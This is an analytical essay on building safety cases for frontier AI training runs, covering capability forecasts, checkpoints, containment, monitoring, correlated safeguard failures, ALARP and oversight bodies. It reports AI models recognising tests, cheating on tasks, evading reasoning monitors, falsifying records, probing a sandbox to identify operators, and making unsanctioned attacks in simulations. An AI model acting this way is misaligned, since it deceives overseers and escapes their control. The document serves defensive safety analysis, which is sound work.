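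Tests of the existing model may also be misleading if it can detect that it is being tested. In 2025 METR checked GPT-5 for this problem by having an AI review the model's reasoning. The review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, though it also found many cases of cheating (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). By November 2026 this kind of check looked less reliable. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), describes more signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

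Measured misbehaviour can fall from one model to the next only because the newer model recognises more tests. Suppose two models each misbehave 10% of the time in real use and in tests they don't recognise, but never in tests they do recognise. If the older model recognises half its tests, testers see misbehaviour 5% of the time. If the newer one recognises 90%, they see it 1% of the time. The developer would report a fivefold improvement, although both models misbehave equally often in real use.

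Models can also mistake a real system for a test, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it took the live internet for a simulation. So a model that behaves well when it thinks the stakes are real might still do damage when it makes this mistake.

Capability tests are probably easier to make reliable than tests of behaviour. Testers can train a copy of the model on the dangerous task and see how far its score rises, which makes it harder for the model to hide an ability. They have no equally direct way to find out what the model would do if it believed nobody was watching.

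### Arguing from the last model to the next

The most practical argument about an untrained model starts with its predecessor. The developer tests the last model thoroughly and adds a margin for expected growth. It then shows either that the next model will stay below a dangerous level, or that the safeguards would hold even if the model reached the top of the margin. During the run, the developer pauses at checkpoints to see whether the model is still within the margin. METR's GPT-5 evaluation was an early step in this direction, which covered the risk from near-future models as well as from GPT-5. METR warned that extending the approach would take considerable work as models rapidly improved.

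Time horizons offer one way to put a number on the margin. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. If *H*<sub>0</sub> is the horizon now and *d* is the doubling time, the horizon after a time *t* is:

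*H* = *H*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>

For a model due in six months:

27 × 2<sup>6/3.6</sup> ≈ 27 × 3.2 ≈ 86 hours

The developer would need to plan for a model that could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person 86 hours, or more than two working weeks. This figure extends a trend across many models, so the model from any one run could fall well above or below it.

The answer also depends on which trend the developer chooses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Growth may speed up further if AI helps develop its successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the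 research probably caused most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

| Assumed doubling time | Growth in six months | Horizon, starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.9 times | 51 hours |
| 131 days | 2.6 times | 71 hours |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 89 days | 4.1 times | 112 hours |
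| 3.6 months, halving to 1.8 after three months | 5.7 times | 153 hours |

Uncertainty about the predecessor can matter more than uncertainty about growth. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 5.5 times the central estimate, so a margin of 3.2 times would not have covered the measurement error. METR had too few long tasks to be more precise. When it changed its task set in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, although the model was the same.

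Starting from public models can also leave out stronger unreleased ones. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that Anthropic's charts included three unreleased models, and that the latest, from November, scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. A developer should start the calculation from its strongest model, which outsiders may not know about.

### Whether the margin measures the right thing

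A time horizon does not measure danger. Nobody has established at what time horizon a model becomes able to escape a sandbox, so the developer would still need separate margins for abilities such as hacking. Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor also does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and some of the rapid early growth in time horizons took less improvement in ability than it seemed to.

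Models are also weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

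If Naam is right, a margin based on METR's trend is far too large for messy research projects. I would be more hesitant to reduce it for hacking, because a program can immediately check whether an attack worked.

 

### Forecasts that were too low

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, missed by more than AI experts did, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September, so a safety case that relied on scores staying below 50% would have failed within the year.

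That is a good reason to make the margin larger than the central forecast suggests, but a weaker reason to expect every forecast to be too low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March this looked much too conservative, and Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is closer to the January forecast, but the comparison is rough because METR had switched to harder tasks.

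### Checkpoints as decision points

A checkpoint is a decision point only if the run stops there and cannot continue until someone has seen the test results. If training continues during testing, the results describe an earlier version of the model. The developer also needs to write down beforehand which results would end the run. Eight of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025 had some conditions for halting development.

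Calendar time is a poor basis for scheduling checkpoints, because METR's trend compares finished models and a single run can make all of its gains in a few weeks. During pretraining, the developer can compare the loss with the forecast and test early if the loss is lower than forecast. Checkpoints need to be closer together during RL, because abilities can grow a great deal while the pretraining loss stays the same.

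Suppose a six-week RL run starts from an existing model and is expected to raise the model's horizon from 27 hours to 86. If growth were steady, the horizon would rise by about 21% a week. But if half the doublings came in one week, it would rise by 78% that week. The safeguards have to hold until the next test, so the developer should plan for a 78% rise.

A model tested straight after pretraining can score much lower than it will a few weeks later, because it has learned to predict text but may not yet use tools well. A short RL run on a copy would show more of what the model could learn to do. That trial needs the same containment as the full run, and even if 300 attempts produced no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1% (the 95% upper bound given by the rule of three).

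### Compute, capability and perplexity as triggers

Training compute is the easiest way for developers and regulators to decide which runs deserve extra scrutiny, because the developer knows its budget before the run starts and can count what it has used. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, set its threshold for frontier models at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But according to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than that. Better methods had done more than extra compute to improve models in recent years. A fixed threshold will therefore miss a growing number of capable models unless somebody keeps lowering it.

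Measured capability is a more direct indicator of danger. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, calls for companies to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. A pre-run safety case can then include a forecast of whether the model will reach that tier. But capability is measured only after at least some of the training. Tests can also become too easy to separate stronger models. Cotra noted that Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, which left little room to tell a stronger model from a much stronger one. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, had warned that capability evaluations were not on track for the role intended for them in policies.

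OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a third trigger. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, calls for shared limits on AI development. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests to decide when a model had reached a threshold. The first safety check would concern how well people can monitor the model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify the first cutoff or the evidence a developer would need to pass.

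Perplexity is useful before a run because a scaling law can forecast it. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a compute limit does not account for. A loss of 0.70 is the edge of the range where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities. At the 2026 rate of improvement, a company with a loss of 0.76 would reach 0.70 in under five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate.

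Kaplan's main objections, as oaoage summarises them, are that perplexity ignores gains from RL, that developers can shift it by changing the training mix or the test format, and that a perplexity limit could push them towards more RL, which may be riskier. The first objection is serious. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so a perplexity limit alone would barely have distinguished them. Companies also measure loss on their own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses are falling but not the losses themselves.

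It would make sense to start a review when any of these measures crosses its threshold. The developer could check planned compute and forecast perplexity before pretraining, then measure capability at each checkpoint and throughout RL. This would trigger some unnecessary reviews, but missing a dangerous model could be much worse.

### A threshold met on expected progress

Anthropic has already acted on a forecast of this kind. Its safety policy has a capability threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current models.

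The words "or expects" allow the threshold to apply before a run begins. If it depended only on observation, it could not apply until a model had crossed it, possibly in the middle of a run. Including expectations lets the developer strengthen its safeguards first, and doubt about the current model's abilities is no longer enough reason to wait.

Outsiders cannot easily check such a forecast. Five days before the filing, METR had published its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR also reported that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. Here the forecast led to more caution, so the secrecy did little harm. If a company used a forecast to argue that its next run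 needed no extra safeguards, a reviewer would have to see the losses, small runs and test results that the forecast was based on.

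## How to build a safety case for a training run

A forecast of a model's abilities is useful only as part of an argument that the run would be safe if the model reached them. On 28 September 2026, three days after pausing training for the second time, OpenAI published guidelines for making that argument, known as a safety case, before it starts or continues a frontier RL run. OpenAI is still working towards this standard, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

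### Evidence on alignment, containment and monitoring

Under the guidelines, a case needs evidence on three parts of the technical work, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a Chinese news report.

**Alignment training** covers what the run will teach the model. Software and staff review the training data, and engineers adjust the graders. AI agents look for and repair tasks that would let a model earn a high score by cheating. The developer also tracks how often the model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour in response.

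**Containment** covers the sandboxes and the research systems that host them. The developer needs several layers of protection and must keep attacking them to find flaws. It must also store the transcripts of all RL training, evaluations and internal use so that nobody can alter them.

**Monitoring** should catch as many cases of known misbehaviour as possible, but this leads to false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless attempt in 1,000, a six-week run with ten million attempts would produce about 10,000 false alarms, or roughly 240 a day. Staff who deal with that many may become as careless as some of Apollo's laboratory workers did, so the company has to pick out a much smaller number of urgent alerts.

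If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert before a set deadline, the affected run now pauses automatically. This is a good rule because runs previously continued when nobody responded. But staff can acknowledge an alert without understanding it, just as they misread the July outage.

### Dissent, vetoes and new facts

Once the authors have finished the safety case, a different staff member looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report. The training team has to respond to this report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

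Three reviewers with vetoes will catch more flawed safety cases than one, but they will often miss the same flaws because they read the same documents under the same deadline. If each independently caught half of all flawed cases, only one in eight would get past all three. With overlapping mistakes, more will. All three also work for the company that wants the run, which limits how far their approval can replace an outsider's.

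The leaders responsible for a run must answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and they are judged on both in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the safety case seriously, but it could also give them a reason to play down an incident unless the company rewards people for reporting problems early.

Dissent depends on whether employees feel safe disagreeing. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment staff, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking information, said they had acted within the company's norms, and wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They are hardly neutral about their own dismissal, but a dissent report is worth little if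 its author fears being dismissed.

The guidelines also open the case to internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, and give auditors enough access to check its claims. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that access to technical information makes an audit better but increases the security risk, and that in-house auditors reduce that risk but are less independent.

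A safety case can also become wrong after it is approved. If someone finds a problem that could undermine it, such as a new software vulnerability, the company must activate a plan to pause every affected run. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng.com), the company should also be able to trace all later uses of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models. Otherwise the model could keep influencing its successors after its own training had stopped.

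After a serious incident, OpenAI's researchers look for the cause by removing parts of the training to see whether the behaviour disappears, or by rerunning the model from the same point to see how often the behaviour recurs. The company then publishes its conclusions. OpenAI said it was still putting these practices in place and expected to revise them.

### The AI Security Institute's approach

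Two weeks later, on 12 October, Britain's AI Security Institute set out the practices it thought developers most urgently needed. It argued that AI progress had outpaced several existing ways of managing risk and overseeing frontier systems. The institute wants to work with the industry to develop best practices that could later inform formal technical standards, but it said it was not seeking to mandate requirements.

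OpenAI's guidelines say a training run should not continue without an approved safety case. With an internal rule like this, a company can halt a run the same day. AISI's work could produce industry-wide practices that outsiders could use to assess such rules, but a developer that ignored those practices would not have to stop its run.

The AI Security Institute's response to its own incident is also a useful model for a safety case's stopping conditions. The institute had given agents internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker. Before resuming its riskiest tests, it reconsidered their design as well as the barriers around them. A developer can do the same with RL tasks. If a task needs live internet access, engineers may be able to build a harmless copy of the website it uses or drop the task.

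Monitoring needs particular care because evidence about it can go out of date. AISI's *Technical primer* (December 2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Korbak and colleagues, who worked on this problem at OpenAI, wrote that monitorability was already degrading and that companies should not adopt designs that would reduce it further.

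A pre-run case is the right place to enforce such a limit, because engineers choose a model's design before they train it. If the new model's reasoning will be harder to read than its predecessor's, the old monitor's track record no longer supports the new safety case.

### Unable, contained or trustworthy

A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause irreversible harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is trustworthy enough not to try. The evidence available before an RL run differs greatly between these arguments.

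Inability is easiest to show for narrow skills. Testers can examine the pretrained model, train a copy on the dangerous task and add a margin for growth. The developer can also filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data. In October 2026 AISI found that this filtering was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, which anyone can download and modify, but would not necessarily survive further training. RL is also further training, so a developer that relies on filtering has to test again at each checkpoint.

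Tests can also underestimate what a model will do with more computation. AISI showed that allowing an agent more computation changes its measured ability, so a developer should give the model at least as much per task in testing as it will have in the run. For hacking, though, the inability argument is becoming harder to make. OpenAI had already concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold, and a more capable successor is unlikely to fall below it.

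Before a run, the best evidence concerns safeguards, because engineers can build and attack them before training starts. But a sandbox that lets nothing out can still leak information about its surroundings to the model inside. In April 2026 AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. Such information may make it easier for a model to recognise a test, or to work out which people and systems to target.

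The argument for trustworthiness is the weakest before a run. Developers can study the previous model's behaviour, the quality of the graders and the results of small trial runs, but none of this shows what the larger run will produce. Even an existing model can be hard to judge. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra left every tempting target alone in its test, yet AISI reported that the model made unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A model can behave safely in one situation and not in another, so a safety case that cited only OpenAI's test would have been misleading.

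Some companies have nevertheless promised arguments of this kind. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes a policy that calls for "an affirmative case" identifying the risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how the company has reduced them. According to a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers are unlikely to learn in time how to tell whether a model is aligned, and even less likely to know they have succeeded, though its author still expects to "muddle through".

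A safety case for a frontier RL run should rest mainly on safeguards, using capability tests to establish what those safeguards have to withstand. A well-behaved model would challenge the safeguards less often, but the case should still be valid if the model behaves badly.

### A case for a six-week run

Take the imagined RL run that starts from a model with a 27-hour time horizon and should raise it to 86 hours. The run will include ten million attempts at tasks. The case covers a named set of machines with no internet access, a fixed list of tools, and all tests of the checkpoints. Its top claim is:

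*The chance that this run leads to irreversible harm is below one in ten million.*

The claim applies until the company approves a new safety case for using the finished model, and the weights stay locked away until then. Five sub-claims support the claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence before the run | Objection | The run stops if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model stays within the abilities that the safeguards can handle | Tests of the starting model and of a copy after a short RL trial, plus a forecast | A time horizon does not measure hacking, and abilities may jump | A weekly test puts the horizon above 86 hours, or hacking ability above a written limit |
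| The model cannot reach systems outside the cluster | Attacks on the barriers by the company's strongest model | The new model will be stronger than the attacker | It makes any unexplained contact outside its sandbox, or someone finds a flaw in a barrier |
| If a barrier fails, the company can halt the run before lasting damage | Timed, unannounced drills with planted misbehaviour | Drills cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that staff can imagine | Nobody answers an urgent alert, or a drill exceeds its time limit |
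| Nobody can steal the weights | An outside team's attempt to steal them, and a review of who has access | An insider may already have permission to copy them | Staff cannot explain a transfer of data or a use of credentials |
| Training does not reward dangerous behaviour | Reviews of tasks and graders, and small trial runs | A larger model may find loopholes that a small one missed | Cheating or escape attempts increase between checkpoints |

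The sub-claims support the top claim by addressing the three routes to lasting damage before release. The first three cover a model that acts on the outside world, and the fourth covers theft of the weights. The fifth, together with the locked storage, shows that a bad disposition can still be corrected. No sub-claim covers theft of the company's methods, so the top claim must either explicitly exclude it or leave it to a separate security case.

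The 86-hour limit comes from the worst week in the forecast, when the horizon could rise by 78%. A model that scores 86 hours at one test could reach about 153 by the next, so the safeguards have to hold at 153. No model that capable exists to test them, so the company could compensate by giving its current model the design documents, a working password and far more time than any training task allows. This is only a substitute for a stronger attacker, and the dissent report should include this limitation.

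The third sub-claim depends on time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

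If 10,000 copies of the model each issued one command every ten seconds, they would issue 35,000 commands in 35 seconds. If staff first took the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for checking its most serious alerts, the copies would issue another 1.8 million. Almost all of the delay comes from deciding whether to stop, so it would be safer for software to pause the run as soon as a serious alert appears and for people to then decide whether it can resume.

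Now suppose that on day 20 a supplier announces a flaw in the software that keeps tasks apart. The company pauses the run and installs the fix, but this alone does not restore the safety case, because the model may already have found the flaw and earned high scores by using it. If so, training has reinforced that behaviour.

Staff therefore search the transcripts for any use of the flaw. If they find any, they return to a checkpoint from before the first use and trace any data or grades that later versions of the model produced. If they find none, they still have to ask whether the model could have hidden it. Whoever wrote the dissent report then reassesses the revised case, and the leaders with vetoes decide again.

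### When safeguards fail together

Whether this evidence could support one in ten million depends largely on whether the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a sandbox, a network barrier and a monitor that halts the run each fail one time in 100. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail on the same occasion is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10<sup>−6</sup>

Now add a common-cause failure, one fault that defeats several safeguards at once. If it happens once in 1,000 occasions, the total becomes:

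10<sup>−3</sup> + (0.999 × 10<sup>−6</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>−3</sup>

The risk is a thousand times higher than first calculated. A fourth safeguard that also fails once in 100 would cut the independent part to 10<sup>−8</sup>, but the total would still be about 10<sup>−3</sup> if the common cause defeated that safeguard too. Making each of the original safeguards ten times more reliable would also barely change the total, but halving the chance of the common cause would halve it. The same arithmetic applies to argument error.

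Training runs have many possible common causes of failure. One administrator account may control the sandbox, the network and the logs. The monitor may be a copy of the model it watches, with the same blind spots. A single decision can also weaken several protections. The agents in the July attack, for instance, were running with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

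A developer can make such failures rarer by giving each safeguard its own credentials, software and staff, and by using different models as monitors. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes one person who expects developers to need "a diverse society of AI models with de-correlated misalignment issues", meaning models that go wrong in different ways. It is uncertain whether developers can build one, since models trained on similar text with similar methods may share faults. They can test for shared faults by checking whether attacks that fool one monitor also fool the others.

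The chance of an escape also depends on whether a common cause lasts for the whole run or can arise afresh on each escape attempt. If the model makes 1,000 serious attempts, independent failures alone give about a 0.1% chance of at least one escape. A configuration error that is present throughout one run in 1,000 adds roughly another 0.1%, for a total of 0.2%. But if each attempt had a one-in-1,000 chance of a new common-cause failure, the chance of at least one escape would be about 63%.

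Not every escape would cause irreversible harm, but the five harmless OpenAI episodes of 2026 are too few to rule out a chance as high as 45% that an escape would. Combined with the more favourable figure of 0.2%, that would put the risk from the run at about one in 1,100. Even if only 1% of escapes caused irreversible harm, the risk would be one in 50,000, which is 200 times the limit in the top claim.

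The case therefore fails by its own standard, even without counting the risk of theft or the chance that its reasoning is wrong. The company could remove tools from the run, shorten it, or wait until it has a barrier that works for a different reason. It could also adopt a looser limit, but the people with vetoes should then know that they are approving a larger risk.

### Whether these are really safety cases

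Safety engineers have a different complaint, that AI researchers adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. Feakins and colleagues argue that the success of safety cases in other fields is a reason to use them for AI only if developers adopt the practices that made them work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that new frontier safety practices often conflict with established risk management and may undermine it.

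Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of AI safety cases. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly rely on testers having found nothing wrong with a finished model. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of careful choices throughout their development. Tests such as firing birds at an engine are only part of the evidence.

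A pre-run case answers part of this objection because it is made before training and can still change the run. But Feakins and colleagues criticise proposals for a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. For example, a data filter that works during pretraining may stop working after RL. Separate approvals for pretraining and RL are still useful, provided they belong to one continuous case that lists, for each stage, the assumptions to be checked at the next.

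They also object to claims that rest on test results without an argument connecting the two. A developer with 1,000 clean tests, for example, must also argue that the tests resembled the run, that the model tried as hard as it could, and that its abilities will not grow beyond the tested range. Spelling out these steps is tedious, but it gives anyone writing a dissent report specific claims to attack.

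A badly done safety case becomes what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision somebody has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks writing a safety case would have "bad epistemic effects" on researchers by making them argue that a model is safe instead of asking whether it is. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case gathers evidence about risks throughout development, which is close to what Greenblatt wants.

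The dissent report is a practical but partial reply to Greenblatt, because the dissenter sees the safety case only after others have chosen the question and collected the evidence. The company would do better to appoint the dissenter at the planning stage, with a budget for tests that the training team did not choose. One sign of whether this works is how often dissent changes a run. If ten reports in a row have led to no changes, either the safety cases are unusually good or the process is producing documents without making the runs safer.

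### Boundaries and unlisted risks

Long's objection about the system boundary applies to the imagined safety case, which covers a named set of machines and their checkpoints. The case leaves out the suppliers of training tasks, staff with permission to copy the weights, and other projects that use the model's output. The training team could not honestly promise that all of these are safe.

One reasonable approach is to record every exclusion from the safety case and name the person responsible for it. For instance, if the case relies on a supplier's tasks being clean, somebody has to inspect them. If nobody accepts responsibility for an important exclusion, the reviewers should refuse the case. Recording exclusions shows what the case is known to leave out, but does not prove that the list is complete.

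The model is a harder problem because it runs on the same machines that produce the evidence about it and may tamper with that evidence, as the July agents did when they falsified records. *Embedded Agency as a lens on LLM systems* applies theory about agents that are part of the environment they reason about. Its author is not convinced that strong safety assurances are possible for systems not designed to be formally verifiable, or that they would arrive in time even if they were possible. Unalterable logs on separate machines help because the model cannot rewrite them later, but they do not stop it from behaving differently when it detects that it is being logged.

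*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviewed five company policies dating from December 2023 to March 2025. The three critics are associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of disaster from advanced AI. They found that companies listed the dangers they could foresee and planned for those, without estimating the total risk. No company stated how much risk it would accept after applying its safeguards.

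The paper says that a framework should estimate the chances of failing to anticipate a dangerous ability, failing to detect it, and being unable to protect adequately against it, and then estimate the remaining risk. It compares the task to crossing a minefield, where avoiding the mines that one can detect is not enough. A defence that covers 99% of the possible routes may still fail almost every time against a system that searches for the other 1%.

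Anthropic's policy acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left them out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand the risk well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding is not a reason to leave a risk out, though a low estimate of it would be. They also note that Anthropic had removed an earlier promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. A company that cannot afford to stop will be tempted to reinterpret any stopping conditions in its safety case.

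One objection to Collman and colleagues' demand for estimates from companies is that the numbers would be guesses. Planetary protection committees multiplied guesses for decades and got answers that differed by many orders of magnitude. Collman and colleagues accept that critics would attack the companies' estimates, but consider that an advantage, because nobody can correct an estimate that a company keeps private.

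A developer could make its guess about the risk from unlisted routes to harm less arbitrary by checking old safety cases against later incidents. If a year's incidents occurred through ten routes and the developer's cases had listed only six of them, it would have no good reason to assume that its next list covers 99%. This method misses routes that no incident has yet revealed, so it is more useful for exposing overconfidence than for supporting a very small estimate of the risk.

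### As low as reasonably practicable

Many safety engineers would say that no industry removes all risk or predicts every failure. British safety law instead requires employers to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An employer has to take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

This means the developer of a training run must explain why it left out each missing safeguard, rather than prove that an escape is impossible. Comparing a run with and without a safeguard is also easier than calculating the total risk. For example, if a second monitor from a different company catches a third of the attacks that the first one misses, that is a good reason to use it, even if nobody knows how many attacks there will be.

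The standard can be very demanding when the possible harm is global. Suppose a safeguard reduces the chance of killing eight billion people by one in a billion, preventing eight expected deaths. The British government values preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would value the safeguard at £16 million. If "grossly disproportionate" means ten times the benefit, the developer would have to spend up to £160 million on it for a single run. By this reasoning, monitoring that takes 20% as much computation as the monitored models could easily be reasonably practicable.

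ALARP still needs an upper limit, because an unacceptable risk can remain after a developer has taken every practicable precaution. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a one-in-10,000 annual risk of death as the most that an activity may impose on a member of the public, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable. The imagined run's more favourable estimate, one in 50,000, would fall between them.

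But those limits are for risks to individuals. If the harm killed everyone, a one-in-50,000 chance would amount to 160,000 expected deaths, yet under the individual limit it would count as no worse than the same risk to one person. A developer who applies ALARP to irreversible harm therefore needs a much stricter ceiling, and the imagined case would fail to meet that too.

In established industries, ALARP usually starts from recognised good practice, which sets the minimum a company must do. Frontier training has little recognised good practice, and AISI's work with developers could help to establish it. The comparison of costs should also include delay. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for four weeks in the autumn of 2026 while it strengthened their environment, so a developer would struggle to argue that a pause of that length was not reasonably practicable.

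## Who can approve, delay or stop a run

The safety case for the imagined six-week RL run did not meet its own standard, but the company's leaders could loosen the limit and start the run the next day. At the end of 2026, neither American nor European law required them to get anyone's permission.

Outside evaluators, regulators, judges, rival companies and foreign governments could have some say over a run. Their influence depends on what triggers a review, who bears the burden of proof, what the reviewer may see and what happens after a refusal.

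### Company leaders and boards

A company's leaders see more of the evidence than anyone else and can stop a run the same day. Under OpenAI's guidelines, any one of several senior leaders can veto a frontier RL run. But leaders can change the rules they work under. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited that decision in November when they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

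The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, although no safety incident had forced it to. The delay helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones.

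*AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes such steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. A company can be more cautious than its policy requires, but outsiders cannot count on the same caution in the next run.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all. When Amodei called for slower progress in September, Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public, which is a conflict of interest even if Amodei is sincere.

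Boards are a partial remedy, since they can hire their own auditors and dismiss a chief executive. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Accord creates no legally binding rules, so a board could overrule its auditors without breaking any law (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reported that the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force.

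### Evaluators with an employee's access

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedded evaluators as the first step of a plan to slow AI development, and Anthropic committed to that step without waiting for its rivals. In October the company agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices.

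Before a run starts, an outside evaluator embedded at the lab can compare the safety case with what engineers are doing. A well-placed evaluator can also pass information between teams. This is only a guess, but someone embedded at OpenAI in late May might have passed one team's early sightings of agent messages to the security staff who later misread the July outage.

A voluntary arrangement is weak because the evaluator can object to a run but cannot stop it, and the company can end the arrangement. The company can also control what the public learns, as Anthropic did when it redacted evidence from METR's assessment.

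Amodei now wants a law that places evaluators in frontier companies, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American policy paper from November 2026, goes further and proposes making the examiners federal officials. They would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards during a model's development. The paper compares them with the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories.

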